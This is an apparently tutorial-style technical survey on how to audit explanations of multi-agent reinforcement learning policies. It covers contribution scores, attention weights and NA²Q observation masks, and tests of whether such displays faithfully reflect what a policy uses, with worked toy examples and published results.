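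This score comes closest of those in this section to testing reliance. It compares a teammate's policy in two states that differ only in agent $i$'s part, so if the policy changes, the teammate relies on something about agent $i$. Measuring only the teammate's certainty can miss such a change, because a teammate that switches from always going left to always going right is equally certain both times. In a football experiment, Selmonaj and colleagues therefore also measured how much the action probabilities changed.

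But their score, which measures an agent's effect on its partner's certainty, can't replace a removal score. The agents in the lamp and clock teams are fully certain at every step, so each would score zero, although none of them can lift the crate alone.

### Reward models with masks and synergy scores

Some recent methods combine contribution scores with other displays, which makes it easier to mistake one for the other. CAST, from Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, splits the reward for a whole episode into individual rewards for each agent at each step:

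$$r^i_t = f^i(C^i \odot s_t,\; a^i_t,\; \varepsilon^i_t)$$

The mask $C^i$ has a 1 for each state feature that affects agent $i$'s individual reward and a 0 for every other feature. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature, and $\varepsilon^i_t$ is noise.

Even a correct mask of this kind shows what determines the reward, not what the agent's policy uses. In the crate task, it should mark the lamp, or the readiness the lamp signals, whether or not any agent watches the lamp. If the model's only inputs are the lamp and the step number, the training episodes can't determine which one belongs in the mask, because the two always match.

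Zhang, Du and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the data determine the mask but identify each individual reward only up to a transformation that preserves or reverses the order of its values. Estimated rewards of 1, 4 and 9 could correspond to true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, or to 3, 2 and 1, in which case the agent's best moments appear to be its worst. An auditor therefore shouldn't compare the sizes of two agents' estimated rewards, or assume without another check that a higher estimate means a higher reward.

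Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, fits a causal model to recorded episodes and uses it to simulate what would happen if an agent followed a baseline policy, such as acting at random or doing nothing. The drop in the outcome $Y$ is the agent's score, $\phi_i$. MACIE also gives each pair a synergy score:

$$\sigma_{ij} = Y(\text{all}) - Y(\text{without } i \text{ and } j) - \phi_i - \phi_j$$

Weinberg interprets a positive synergy score as cooperation and a negative one as interference or redundancy. With removal scores in the formula, the signs are reversed. The crate agents achieve nothing without each other, but their synergy is 10 − 0 − 11 − 11 = −12. In the three-agent example, agents 2 and 3 can replace each other, so both have removal scores of zero. Their synergy is 6 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 6, even though they are redundant. An auditor should reverse the sign before interpreting this score.

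### From contribution to information

To calculate Shapley values for the lamp team and the clock team, let absent agents wait at every step and count the points up to step 5. An empty team earns 0. A single agent lifts alone at step 5 and earns −1, and the full team earns 10. Each agent joins first in half of the orders and second in the other half:

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(10 - (-1)\big) = 5$$

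These numbers are the same for both teams, because an agent left alone still lifts at step 5 whether it watches the lamp or counts.

The difference rewards can differ between the two teams if the episode continues. Suppose the crate stays ready, the lamp stays lit and the episode runs for another three steps. A lone lamp agent keeps lifting and ends on −4, while a lone clock agent lifts once and ends on −1. The difference rewards are then 14 in the lamp team and 11 in the clock team. The Shapley values are still 5 in both teams, because two interchangeable agents must split the 10 points equally.

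The difference rewards changed because removing a partner created a situation that never occurred in training, in which the lamp was lit after step 5. But an auditor who saw only the values 14 and 11 might conclude that the lamp agents are more valuable. The useful evidence is in the record of the remaining agent's actions, which is not included in the score.

When Heuillet and colleagues gave three predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the faster predators had higher Shapley values. These values correctly reflect contribution. But a fast predator can contribute more than its teammates without reading the situation any better, so a high Shapley value doesn't show what an agent responds to.

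Low scores can be more informative. In Harvest, Heuillet and colleagues found that one of the six agents had a Shapley value close to zero, and recordings showed it wandering without picking apples. When they removed it, the team still earned about 450 units and the other agents' values barely changed. The team's success therefore didn't depend on anything that agent observed.

Redundant agents are the exception. Suppose three agents watch the lamp, any two can lift the crate, and a third lifting with them does no harm. Removing any one agent doesn't lower the team's score, so each has a difference reward of zero even though all three use the lamp. Their Shapley values are about 3.3 each, which at least shows that they aren't idle. If Shapley values take too much computation, the auditor can remove agents in pairs as well as singly. In this team, removing any two leaves one agent, who can't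 lift the crate alone.

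## Read each agent's attention weights and observation masks

A removal score is one number for a whole agent, while attention weights and observation masks give a number for each thing the agent might have used, such as an item of food, a teammate or an enemy's health. This seems closer to what the auditor wants, but how much the auditor can learn from these numbers depends on which network produces them.

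| Display | Network that produces it | Does that network affect the action after training? | What the display can show in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the policy | The network that picks the action | Yes | How the policy mixes its inputs |
| Attention in a critic | A network that estimates returns during training | No | Whose information helped to predict the return |
| Separate observation mask | A side network attached to the agent | No | Whatever the mask's own training loss favours |

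### Attention inside the acting policy

An attention layer computes a score and a vector $v_k$ from each input. It turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to 1, then passes on the weighted sum:

$$\text{output} = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

If the attention layer is part of an agent's policy, its weights help compute the agent's action, so they are more likely to explain that action than any credit in a mixing network.

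Motokawa and Sugawara (2021), in *MAT-DQN*, put attention into each agent's own network and found that agents singled out the teammates worth coordinating with. Motokawa and Sugawara (2023), in *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, then studied how an agent's attention changes with its situation. Their architecture, DA6-X, first turns background facts, such as the agent's position on the whole map, into a summary vector. It then combines this vector with the agent's local view through attention layers and passes only the updated summary to the part of the network that picks the action. The heatmap shows how strongly each patch of the local view feeds into that summary. In the previous version, DA3-X, the background facts bypass the attention layers, so they can't affect its heatmap.

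Eight agents were trained to collect two types of object on a 25×25 grid, each seeing the 7×7 square around itself. An agent earns 1 point for collecting an object of an assigned type in an assigned quarter of the map and loses 1 for a collision. These rewards are individual, whereas most of this literature uses a shared reward. Type B agents collect triangles in the upper right and lower left. Type C agents collect both types of object in the upper half only, so they compete with type B in the upper right and have no reason to collect anything in the lower left.

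Motokawa and Sugawara placed a trained type B agent in several staged situations with a type C agent nearby. In the first two rows below, the local view is the same and only the location on the map differs. In the last two, two triangles lie at equal distances to the left and right, and the agent also receives the positions of objects it can't see.

| Situation | Attention weight on the type C agent | Type B agent's move |
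|---|---|---|
| Upper right, type C beside the nearer triangle | 0.128 | Towards the farther triangle |
| Lower left, same local view | 0.106 | Towards the nearer triangle |
| Two equally distant triangles, type C on the right | 0.062 | Left |
| Same, with seven more objects out of sight on the right | 0.124 | Right, alongside type C |

They take the drop from 0.128 to 0.106 as confirmation that the agent has learned when type C is a rival worth yielding to. The agent's moves are better evidence for this than its attention weights. When its location changed but its local view stayed the same, the agent acted differently, which shows without a heatmap that the policy relies on location in that situation.

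The weights are harder to interpret. The agent keeps away from type C at a weight of 0.128 but goes the same way as type C at 0.124. Since similar weights can accompany opposite reactions, we can't tell from the weight how the type C agent's presence affected the decision. The table also describes single moments, with no count of how often the pattern holds. Motokawa and Sugawara acknowledge that they evaluated the explanations only qualitatively, which they write "may be fatal in critical applications" such as self-driving.

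When given their location, DA6-X agents trained with DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, scored 450 points per episode, against 398 for DA3-X and 282 for a plain DQN network. The plain network had scored 349 without the location, so the extra information made it worse. This is good evidence that the architecture helps agents benefit from knowing where they are. It doesn't test the heatmaps, because a policy could score 450 with attention weights that a human would misread.

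It is easy to construct such a policy for the crate task. Suppose a clock agent has one attention layer with two inputs, the lamp and the step number, and lifts when the output is positive. The lamp's weight is always 0.8 and the step number's is 0.2. The lamp's $v$ is 0 whether or not the lamp is lit, and the step number's $v$ is 5 at step 5 and −5 at every other step. The output is then

$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1 \ \text{ at step 5,} \qquad 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -1 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

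This agent lifts by the clock, yet a heatmap would put four-fifths of its attention on a lamp that has no effect.

In a single layer, the auditor can catch this by reporting the products $\alpha_k v_k$ instead of the weights. This works less well with several layers, because after the first one the vector for a patch already contains information from other patches. An input can also affect the output by changing the weights on everything else. In DA6-X, the agent's location determined which triangle the agent went for, even though the location isn't a patch on the heatmap.

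### Attention inside a training-time critic

In the multi-actor-attention-critic (MAAC), which Shariq Iqbal and Fei Sha published in 2019, the attention belongs to the critic. To estimate agent $i$'s return, the critic uses that agent's observation and action together with a weighted sum over its teammates:

$$x_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a vector computed from teammate $j$'s observation and action. Motokawa and Sugawara cite MAAC as showing how agents selectively focus on one another. But the weights describe how the critic, not the acting policy, combines information about the agents.

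The difference matters most when the critic has information that the agent lacks. In a larger crate team, for example, only agent 2 might be able to see the lamp. A good critic for agent 1 might then give agent 2 a heavy weight, since agent 2's observation shows whether a lift will bring a reward. Agent 1's policy would have to rely on something else, perhaps the step number, so the critic's weights would highlight information that agent 1 isn't using.

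With the original pair of crate agents, the MAAC weights are useless for a simpler reason. Each agent has only one teammate and the weights must sum to 1, so the weight on that teammate is 1 at every step. The weights would therefore be the same for the lamp team and the clock team.

In a larger team, a heavy weight can still help the auditor decide where to look for task-relevant information, because it suggests whose observations help to predict success. The attention in Qatten's and NA²Q's mixing networks can be used the same way.

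### How NA²Q produces a mask

NA²Q's masks come from neither kind of attention. Liu and colleagues attach a variational autoencoder to the agents, which is a pair of networks that compresses data into a short random code and then expands the code again. The steps are:

1. The agent's recurrent network takes the current observation, the previous action and its previous internal state. It outputs a new internal state $h$, which has 64 numbers, and the agent's individual values.
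2. An encoder turns the agent's history into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, then draws a random vector $z$ from the normal distribution they define. Liu and colleagues call $z$ the agent's identity semantic.
3. A decoder turns $z$ into one number for each observed feature. A sigmoid function squeezes these numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and the result is the mask $\mathcal{M}$.
4. During training, the method multiplies each feature by its mask value and compares the result with the original observation.

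In the published pseudocode, the agent selects its action before the decoder generates the mask. The agent also computes the individual values from the full observation, so the mask doesn't affect them either. An auditor could set every mask value to 0 without changing the agent's actions.

During training, the mixing network uses the vector $z$ to set the credits. Liu and colleagues argue that this removes a spurious correlation, but their claim is about the credits and wouldn't show that the mask explains the action.

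The loss for the autoencoder has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \underbrace{\sum_i \lVert o_i - \mathcal{M}_i \odot o_i \rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)}_{\text{KL term}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \lVert \mathcal{M}_i \rVert_1}_{L_1 \text{ penalty}}$$

The reconstruction term is the squared difference between the original observation and the masked one. The decoder only sets how much to dim each feature, whereas an ordinary autoencoder has to rebuild its input from $z$. A mask of all ones would therefore reproduce the observation perfectly even if $z$ contained no information. The $L_1$ penalty discourages such a mask by adding up the mask values. The KL term measures how far the distribution of $z$ departs from a fixed standard one, so it penalizes the encoder for the information about the history that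 $z$ carries.

The full training loss is the squared error of the joint value plus 0.1 times the mask loss. According to the equations, the two parts train different components:

| Component | Does the mask loss train it? | Does the value error train it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Yes | No |
| Encoder | Yes | Yes, through the credits |
| Agent's recurrent network | Yes, unless the code blocks the gradient at $h$ | Yes |

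The last row matters for any later search for encoded information. If the mask loss reaches the recurrent network, training for the display pushes the agent to store the sizes of its features in $h$. A probe could then recover information that was stored for the display and that the policy never needed. The paper uses separate optimisers for the agents and the autoencoder, but this doesn't determine whether gradients from the mask loss reach the agents. An auditor can find out by running one update of the code that Liu and colleagues released, with the value error switched off, and checking whether the agent's weights change.

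### Which mask minimises the loss

The loss is simple enough to solve for one feature $o$. Leave aside the KL term and the value error for now, and suppose the decoder can produce any mask value $m$ for a given internal state $h$. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(o - m\,o)^2 \mid h\big] + m = (1-m)^2\,\mathbb{E}[o^2 \mid h] + m$$

Raising $m$ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2(1-m)\,\mathbb{E}[o^2 \mid h] = 1$, so the best mask is

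$$m^* = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1}{2\,\mathbb{E}[o^2 \mid h]}\right)$$

A sigmoid can't output exactly 0, but it can come arbitrarily close. The factor of 0.1 makes no difference because it multiplies both terms.

If the feature's expected square is 0.25, the best mask is 0. An expected square of 1 gives 0.5, and an expected square of 4 gives 0.875. The best mask depends only on this expected square, not on the agent's action, its individual values or the team's reward.

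In the crate task, a lit lamp with the code 1 gets a mask of 0.5 in both the lamp team and the clock team. If the step number is also part of the observation, its mask depends on how the designer wrote it down:

| How the designer codes the inputs | Lamp's mask at step 5 | Step number's mask at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lit lamp is 1, step number is 5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Lit lamp is 1, step number is a fraction of five | 0.5 | 0.5 |
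| Lit lamp is 2, step number is a fraction of five | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Lit lamp is 0 and dark lamp is 1, step number is a fraction of five | 0 | 0.5 |

All four codings give the agents the same information and allow the same policies. With the first coding, the lamp team's mask would highlight the step number, which that team ignores. With the third, the clock team's mask would highlight the lamp.

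#### The effect of the KL term

Adding the KL term makes the mask even less likely to highlight small features. In the lamp example, with 1 for lit and 0 for dark, a mask of 0.5 at the lit step cuts that step's loss from 1 to 0.75, which saves an average of 0.05 per step over the five steps. But the mask can rise at the right step only if $z$ reveals whether the lamp is lit. That raises the average KL term by at least the lamp's entropy, 0.72 bits, or 0.50 in the natural-logarithm units of the loss.

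Encoding the lamp in $z$ would add ten times as much to the loss as it removes, and encoding only a hint about the lamp would also increase the loss. So the mask that minimizes the loss stays near 0 for the lamp at every step, in both teams. The lamp's mask value could still rise if $z$ carried the lamp's state for some other reason, such as helping the mixing network set the credits. Encoding a larger feature can lower the loss overall, because the reduction grows with the square of the feature while the entropy stays the same.

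Scale affects other methods too. NASDAQ, a 2026 reinforcement learning method that Wizwand summarises, trains its network to predict normalised observations because features with large ranges would otherwise dominate the loss. Normalising would make NA²Q's masks easier to compare across features, but the formula still wouldn't include the policy.

#### A mask loss that depends on use

To do that, a designer could compare what the agent computes from the full observation with what it computes from the masked one. Suppose a feature adds $w \cdot o$ to the agent's preference for lifting. Replacing the reconstruction term with the squared change in that preference gives

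$$(wo - w\,m\,o)^2 + m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m^* = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1}{2w^2\,\mathbb{E}[o^2 \mid h]}\right)$$

If the lamp team has $w = 2$ for the lamp, the best mask for a lit lamp is 0.875. In the clock team $w$ is 0, so the loss is $m$ and the best mask is 0. The mask would therefore distinguish the two teams, but neither has encountered a partly dimmed lamp, and a real network might respond to one erratically.

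### Food in the foraging heatmaps

The formula predicts heatmaps with bright areas on visible food, much like those Liu and colleagues published, for reasons unrelated to the policy.

How similar depends on how the food appears in the observation, and Liu and colleagues don't state what scaling they used. Suppose that the open-source game's triplets enter the loss unscaled, with coordinates running from 0 to 4 within the 5×5 view. Three items would get the following masks:

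| Item | Observation | Masks for the two coordinates and the level |
|---|---|---|
| Level-2 food, far from the zero corner of the view | (4, 3, 2) | 0.97, 0.94, 0.875 |
| Level-1 food in the zero corner | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Food out of sight | (−1, −1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The third item has brighter coordinates than the second, even though the agent can see the second and can't see the third. The first item would still look like something the agent is watching closely.

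The match with human expectations is even closer if the observation is a grid in which each cell holds the level of the food there, or 0 if the cell is empty. The formula then leaves every empty cell dark and gives food a mask of 0.5 at level 1, 0.875 at level 2 and 0.94 at level 3. The heatmap would show bright food on a dark background for any policy, including one that ignored food.

Liu and colleagues also chart the masks over a whole foraging episode and note that they change when the environment changes. That is expected too, since the observed numbers change. A team that forages well from random starting positions probably does use what it sees of the food, but the heatmaps would look much the same if it didn't.

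An auditor can check how much of a published mask is due to the size of the feature values alone. For each recorded observation, the auditor computes $1 - 1/(2o^2)$ for every feature value $o$, sets negative results to 0, and compares the results with the mask. If they agree closely, the mask adds little information beyond the observation itself.

Comparing masks between agents doesn't avoid the problem. Poupart and colleagues suggest looking for learned biases by comparing what different agents in a team perceive. But in NA²Q, all the agents share one value network and one autoencoder, so two agents with the same history would get the same mask, apart from the randomness in $z$. A difference between their heatmaps therefore reflects different histories rather than different ways of deciding.

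### Health in the StarCraft masks

The StarCraft evidence doesn't fit the formula. Liu and colleagues plotted one agent's masks for its own health and the health of its two allies during a single battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots. The mask for a unit's health rose when that unit took damage. Enemies attacked agent 2 first, then agent 3, then agent 1, and the masks peaked in the same order.

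SMAC by default divides each observed feature by its maximum, and Liu and colleagues say they kept the original settings. Health should therefore run from 1 for an unhurt unit to 0 for a dead one. The formula gives a mask of 0.5 at full health, 0.22 at 80% and 0 below about 71%, so the mask should fall as a unit takes damage.

The terms left out of the derivation can't easily account for this. Both the KL term and the value error act on the encoder, so they can change what $z$ contains. Neither of them trains the decoder. Whatever $z$ contains, the decoder's best response is still the same formula with $z$ in place of $h$, which means that the mask rises with $\mathbb{E}[o^2 \mid z]$. It follows that

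$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(m^*(z),\, o^2\big) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(m^*(z),\, \mathbb{E}[o^2 \mid z]\big) \geq 0$$

A fully trained decoder can't, on average across the training data, give health a higher mask when health is lower. The published chart shows the reverse, at least in that battle.

One possible explanation is that this battle is unusual, since the inequality concerns an average over all the training data. Another is that the decoder is not close to its optimum, because it is a small network with a 32-unit hidden layer and has to keep up with agents that are still learning. A third applies only to an ally's health. SMAC fills in zeros for allies that are out of sight, so the mask should rise when an ally comes into view, which may happen just as the fighting starts. This can't explain the result for an agent's own health.

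A different encoding of health would explain all of it. If the software subtracted the average health and divided by the standard deviation, an unhurt unit might have a value near 0.5 and a badly hurt one a value of −2. The masks would then be 0 and 0.875, rising with damage as Liu and colleagues report. But SMAC's usual settings don't standardise health this way, and Liu and colleagues don't mention doing so.

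We can't tell which of these is right from the chart alone. Plotting mask against health over a few hundred battles would show whether the rise is typical. If it is, we can freeze the agents and train a new, larger autoencoder on their recorded histories until the loss stops falling. If the rise then disappears, it came from incomplete training.

If the rise is real and survives, it would show that the agent's internal state encodes damage, provided the encoder receives only $h$, because the decoder would have no other source for that information. The encoder does receive only $h$ in the part of the pseudocode that generates the displayed masks. Elsewhere, the pseudocode gives it the current observation along with the previous internal state, so the mask could track damage that the agent's own network had discarded. In neither case would the mask show whether a Stalker retreats *because*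 its health is low, since the agent picks its move without the mask. To test that, the auditor has to change the health reading and see whether the Stalker still retreats.

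## Test whether a mask or weight reflects what the policy uses

An auditor can predict much of what NA²Q's mask will show from the formula for its training loss. Most displays have no such formula, so the auditor has to test their *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the policy computes and acts on. Researchers developed the main tests between 2018 and 2022 on image classifiers, language models and Atari players, and an auditor can adapt them to teams of agents.

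### Randomise the policy's weights

The auditor produces the display for a set of recorded observations, replaces the policy's trained weights with random numbers, and produces the display again for the same observations. Randomising the weights destroys what the policy learned, so a faithful display should change a lot, and one that barely changes fails the test.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps of the parts of an image that supposedly drive a network's prediction. They randomised the weights of image networks layer by layer, starting from the output. The maps from two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers were randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without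 using the network.

The auditor should compare the maps numerically as well as by eye. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, even though the correlation between the old and new values had dropped to about zero.

A second version of the test randomises what the network learns from. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised the wrong labels. For a team, the auditor could shuffle the rewards. Based on the formula for NA²Q's mask, visible food should stay bright in a team trained this way.

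A method can also fail because of the choice of test images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed when the test images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model, whose maps changed considerably.

For NA²Q, the result depends on which weights the auditor randomises. In networks of this kind, a final layer usually turns the agent's internal state into individual values. Randomising only that layer makes the agent's choices arbitrary, but the mask's encoder and decoder still receive the same inputs. The mask therefore fails the test, because it stays the same apart from the random draw in its code. Randomising the recurrent network too would feed noise to the encoder and change the mask, which would look like a pass.

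Even a genuine pass shows only that the display depends on the policy. The clock agent that puts four-fifths of its attention on a useless lamp would pass, because replacing its weights with random ones would almost certainly change its heatmap.

### Delete or move what the display highlights

To run a deletion test, the auditor replaces the most strongly highlighted features with uninformative values and counts how often the agent's action changes, then repeats this with an equal number of randomly chosen features. The display passes if deleting the highlighted features changes the action clearly more often than deleting the random ones. Chen and colleagues used a similar comparison with random selection to check EMAI's ranking of whole agents.

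Zero can be informative, since it can mean that the lamp is dark or that food is at the edge of the agent's view. In foraging, the game's own code for an item out of sight, (−1, −1, 0), is a better replacement because the agents saw it in training. The auditor should also delete features in groups, since an agent that can act on either of two features won't change its action when only one is deleted.

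Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, removed each word in turn from the text given to a network and compared the change in output with the word's attention weight. For networks that read in both directions, the average rank correlation between attention weight and change in output ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the task. A correlation of 0.3, typical for film reviews, means the two rankings agree on the order of about 65% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

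The correlation was about 0.375 higher, on average, in simpler networks that process each word separately than in recurrent networks. In a recurrent network, the state at each word also contains information about the surrounding words, so a weight at that position doesn't apply to that word alone. Recurrent agents have the same problem across time steps, because their current state contains information from earlier steps.

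Another option is to move a highlighted object and see whether the highlight and the agent's behaviour follow it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims in 11 papers about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When they moved the gap, the highlighting didn't consistently follow it.

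In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score. Researchers froze the score, reset it, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers, and ran each version 50 times. Total reward fell by different amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed. The agent did depend on the displayed score, as the map suggested, but the brightness of the highlighting didn't indicate how much each change would reduce reward. Moving enemies closer to the player also had almost no effect on how brightly the map highlighted them, contrary to what the researchers had expected from watching the game.

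Liu and colleagues' claim about the foraging masks has the same form as those 40 explanations. Moving the food would probably move the mask's bright area too, because the mask follows large feature values, so the auditor must also record the agent's actions. Atrey and colleagues used agents without memory and warn that repeated changes work poorly with recurrent agents, which can remember earlier changes. The auditor should therefore start each test of NA²Q's agents from a fresh copy of the same recorded history.

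### Replace the attention weights

If a display shows attention weights inside the policy, the auditor can shuffle them among the inputs, or make them equal, without changing anything else. If the action stays the same, the original pattern of weights wasn't needed for that choice. If the action changes, the weights affect it, but the auditor still has to find out what information each input carries.

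Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. In a negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but shuffling them changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01. For this review, they found a set that highlighted "was" instead. When hospital notes indicated diabetes, however, shuffling often changed the prediction substantially, perhaps because a few words were decisive.

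In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

In their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news-sorting tasks, using equal attention weights lowered the score by less than 0.01, so they dropped those tasks. They then trained an "adversary", a network that had to match the original network's predictions across the whole dataset while using different attention weights. Finally, they gave each network's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, to see whether the weights picked out useful words.

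The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Original network | Original design with equal weights | Simple network with original's weights | Simple network with adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
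| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The original networks' attention weights were useful to another network, and in three of the four tasks the adversary's weights were much worse. This is good evidence that training hadn't produced arbitrary weights. But the adversaries scored about as well as the original networks on all four tasks, with very different attention weights. The second result matters more for an auditor, because networks that behave almost identically can have very different heatmaps.

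In the clock agent with weights of 0.8 on the lamp and 0.2 on the step number, swapping the weights changes the output from 1 to 4 at step 5 and from −1 to −4 at other steps. The agent still lifts only at step 5, so the test correctly shows that the lamp's larger weight on the heatmap doesn't affect when the agent lifts. Moving all the weight to the lamp would stop the agent from lifting, but only by removing the step number. The auditor should therefore try several replacements and note which input each one suppresses.

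Two studies found similar mismatches in large language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a model that had been instructed not to use a certain word. Its average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word anyway and 0.012 when it avoided it. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five messages inserted into a model's work, using 36 matched cases. The message that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only one that had an effect ranked third in attention. These comparisons show that the amount of attention can be a poor predictor of behaviour. They don't rule out that attention affected behaviour, because neither involved replacing the weights.

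### Why a mathematical guarantee doesn't settle the question

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why researchers use attention as an explanation when other methods are designed to measure the importance of inputs. Two popular ones are integrated gradients and SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a model's input features. Both have attractive mathematical properties, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these properties don't guarantee that a method correctly describes how the model responds to a feature.

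The first property is *completeness*. The scores $\phi_j$ of all the features must add up to the difference between the model's output for the example $x$ and its average output over a chosen baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The second is *linearity*. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose an agent's preference for lifting, $f$, depends only on the lamp's brightness, which ranges from 0 to 1. The brightness is now 0.9, and the baseline is a dark lamp. Because brightness is the only feature, completeness fixes its score at $f(0.9) - f(0)$. For each of the three possible agents below, the preference changes linearly between the listed points.

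| Agent | Preference at brightness 0 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | At 1.0 | Lamp's score at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Agents A and B have the same score, but slightly dimming the lamp affects B and not A. Agents B and C respond identically to slight dimming, but their scores differ, and C's score of 0 wrongly suggests that the lamp doesn't matter.

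The proof generalises this construction. It fixes the model's behaviour near the example and bends the function elsewhere until the score takes any desired value. This works if the model is flexible enough, as neural networks generally are, and if the baseline includes values outside the fixed region. The main theorem then follows for any rule that uses only the score to decide whether a model has one local behaviour or another:

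$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose an auditor uses the rule to decide whether the model responds to a feature. Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case rate of detecting a response, and specificity is its worst-case rate of correctly finding none. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, so the rule is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Trained networks might still be easier to interpret than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and some other local methods did better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets.

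The theorem doesn't cover attention weights or NA²Q's masks, which needn't add up to a change in output. It also allows simple exceptions. If the lamp is the agent's only input and is either on or off, the lamp's score against a dark baseline equals the effect of switching it off.

Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a remedy in which the model is queried repeatedly with changed inputs. In their example with ten features, roughly 20,000 queries would detect a response more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. An agent's small network can process that many observations quickly.

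### Plant a cue and see whether the display reveals it

The auditor can also train some models to use a particular cue and others to ignore it, then compare their displays. A display passes if it highlights the cue only in the models that use it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on networks trained to estimate a patient's age group from hand X-rays. In some training sets, every image of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. To confirm which networks used the tag, the researchers added it to images from other age groups. They counted a network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of its predictions switched to "before puberty". They counted a network as normal only if less than 10% of its predictions switched for every cue they tested.

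They then measured how similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity.

| Method | Network that uses the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. In a task with dog breeds, the gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better when the network ignored the tag (0.76 against 0.71). When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, all four methods revealed it poorly.

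Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who weren't warned about possible spurious cues didn't reliably reject the faulty classifier, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only users of TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept that the user names, so the user needs to suspect the right cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues when researchers compare explanations from models with and without those cues.

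### What the MAGIC-MASK fidelity score measures

Multi-agent researchers also report "fidelity" scores, which may not measure faithfulness. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) presents a method for finding the steps where an agent's decision matters most. At each step, a mask network outputs a number between 0 and 1. The agent follows its policy if the number is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise. The method therefore changes the agent's actions at selected steps but does not change the features it observes.

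Maliha and Hougen tested it on Connect 4, Pong, the card game Doudizhu and a driving simulation.

| Score | MAGIC-MASK | Four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of agents' behaviour under shared masking ("fidelity") | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Reward lost after randomising actions at "critical" steps | 15.0% to 16.2% | 10.1% to 14.9% |

The fidelity score compares agents with one another, so two agents that ignore the same feature can get a high score. The loss of reward is closer to a deletion test, but Maliha and Hougen report no comparison with randomly chosen steps.

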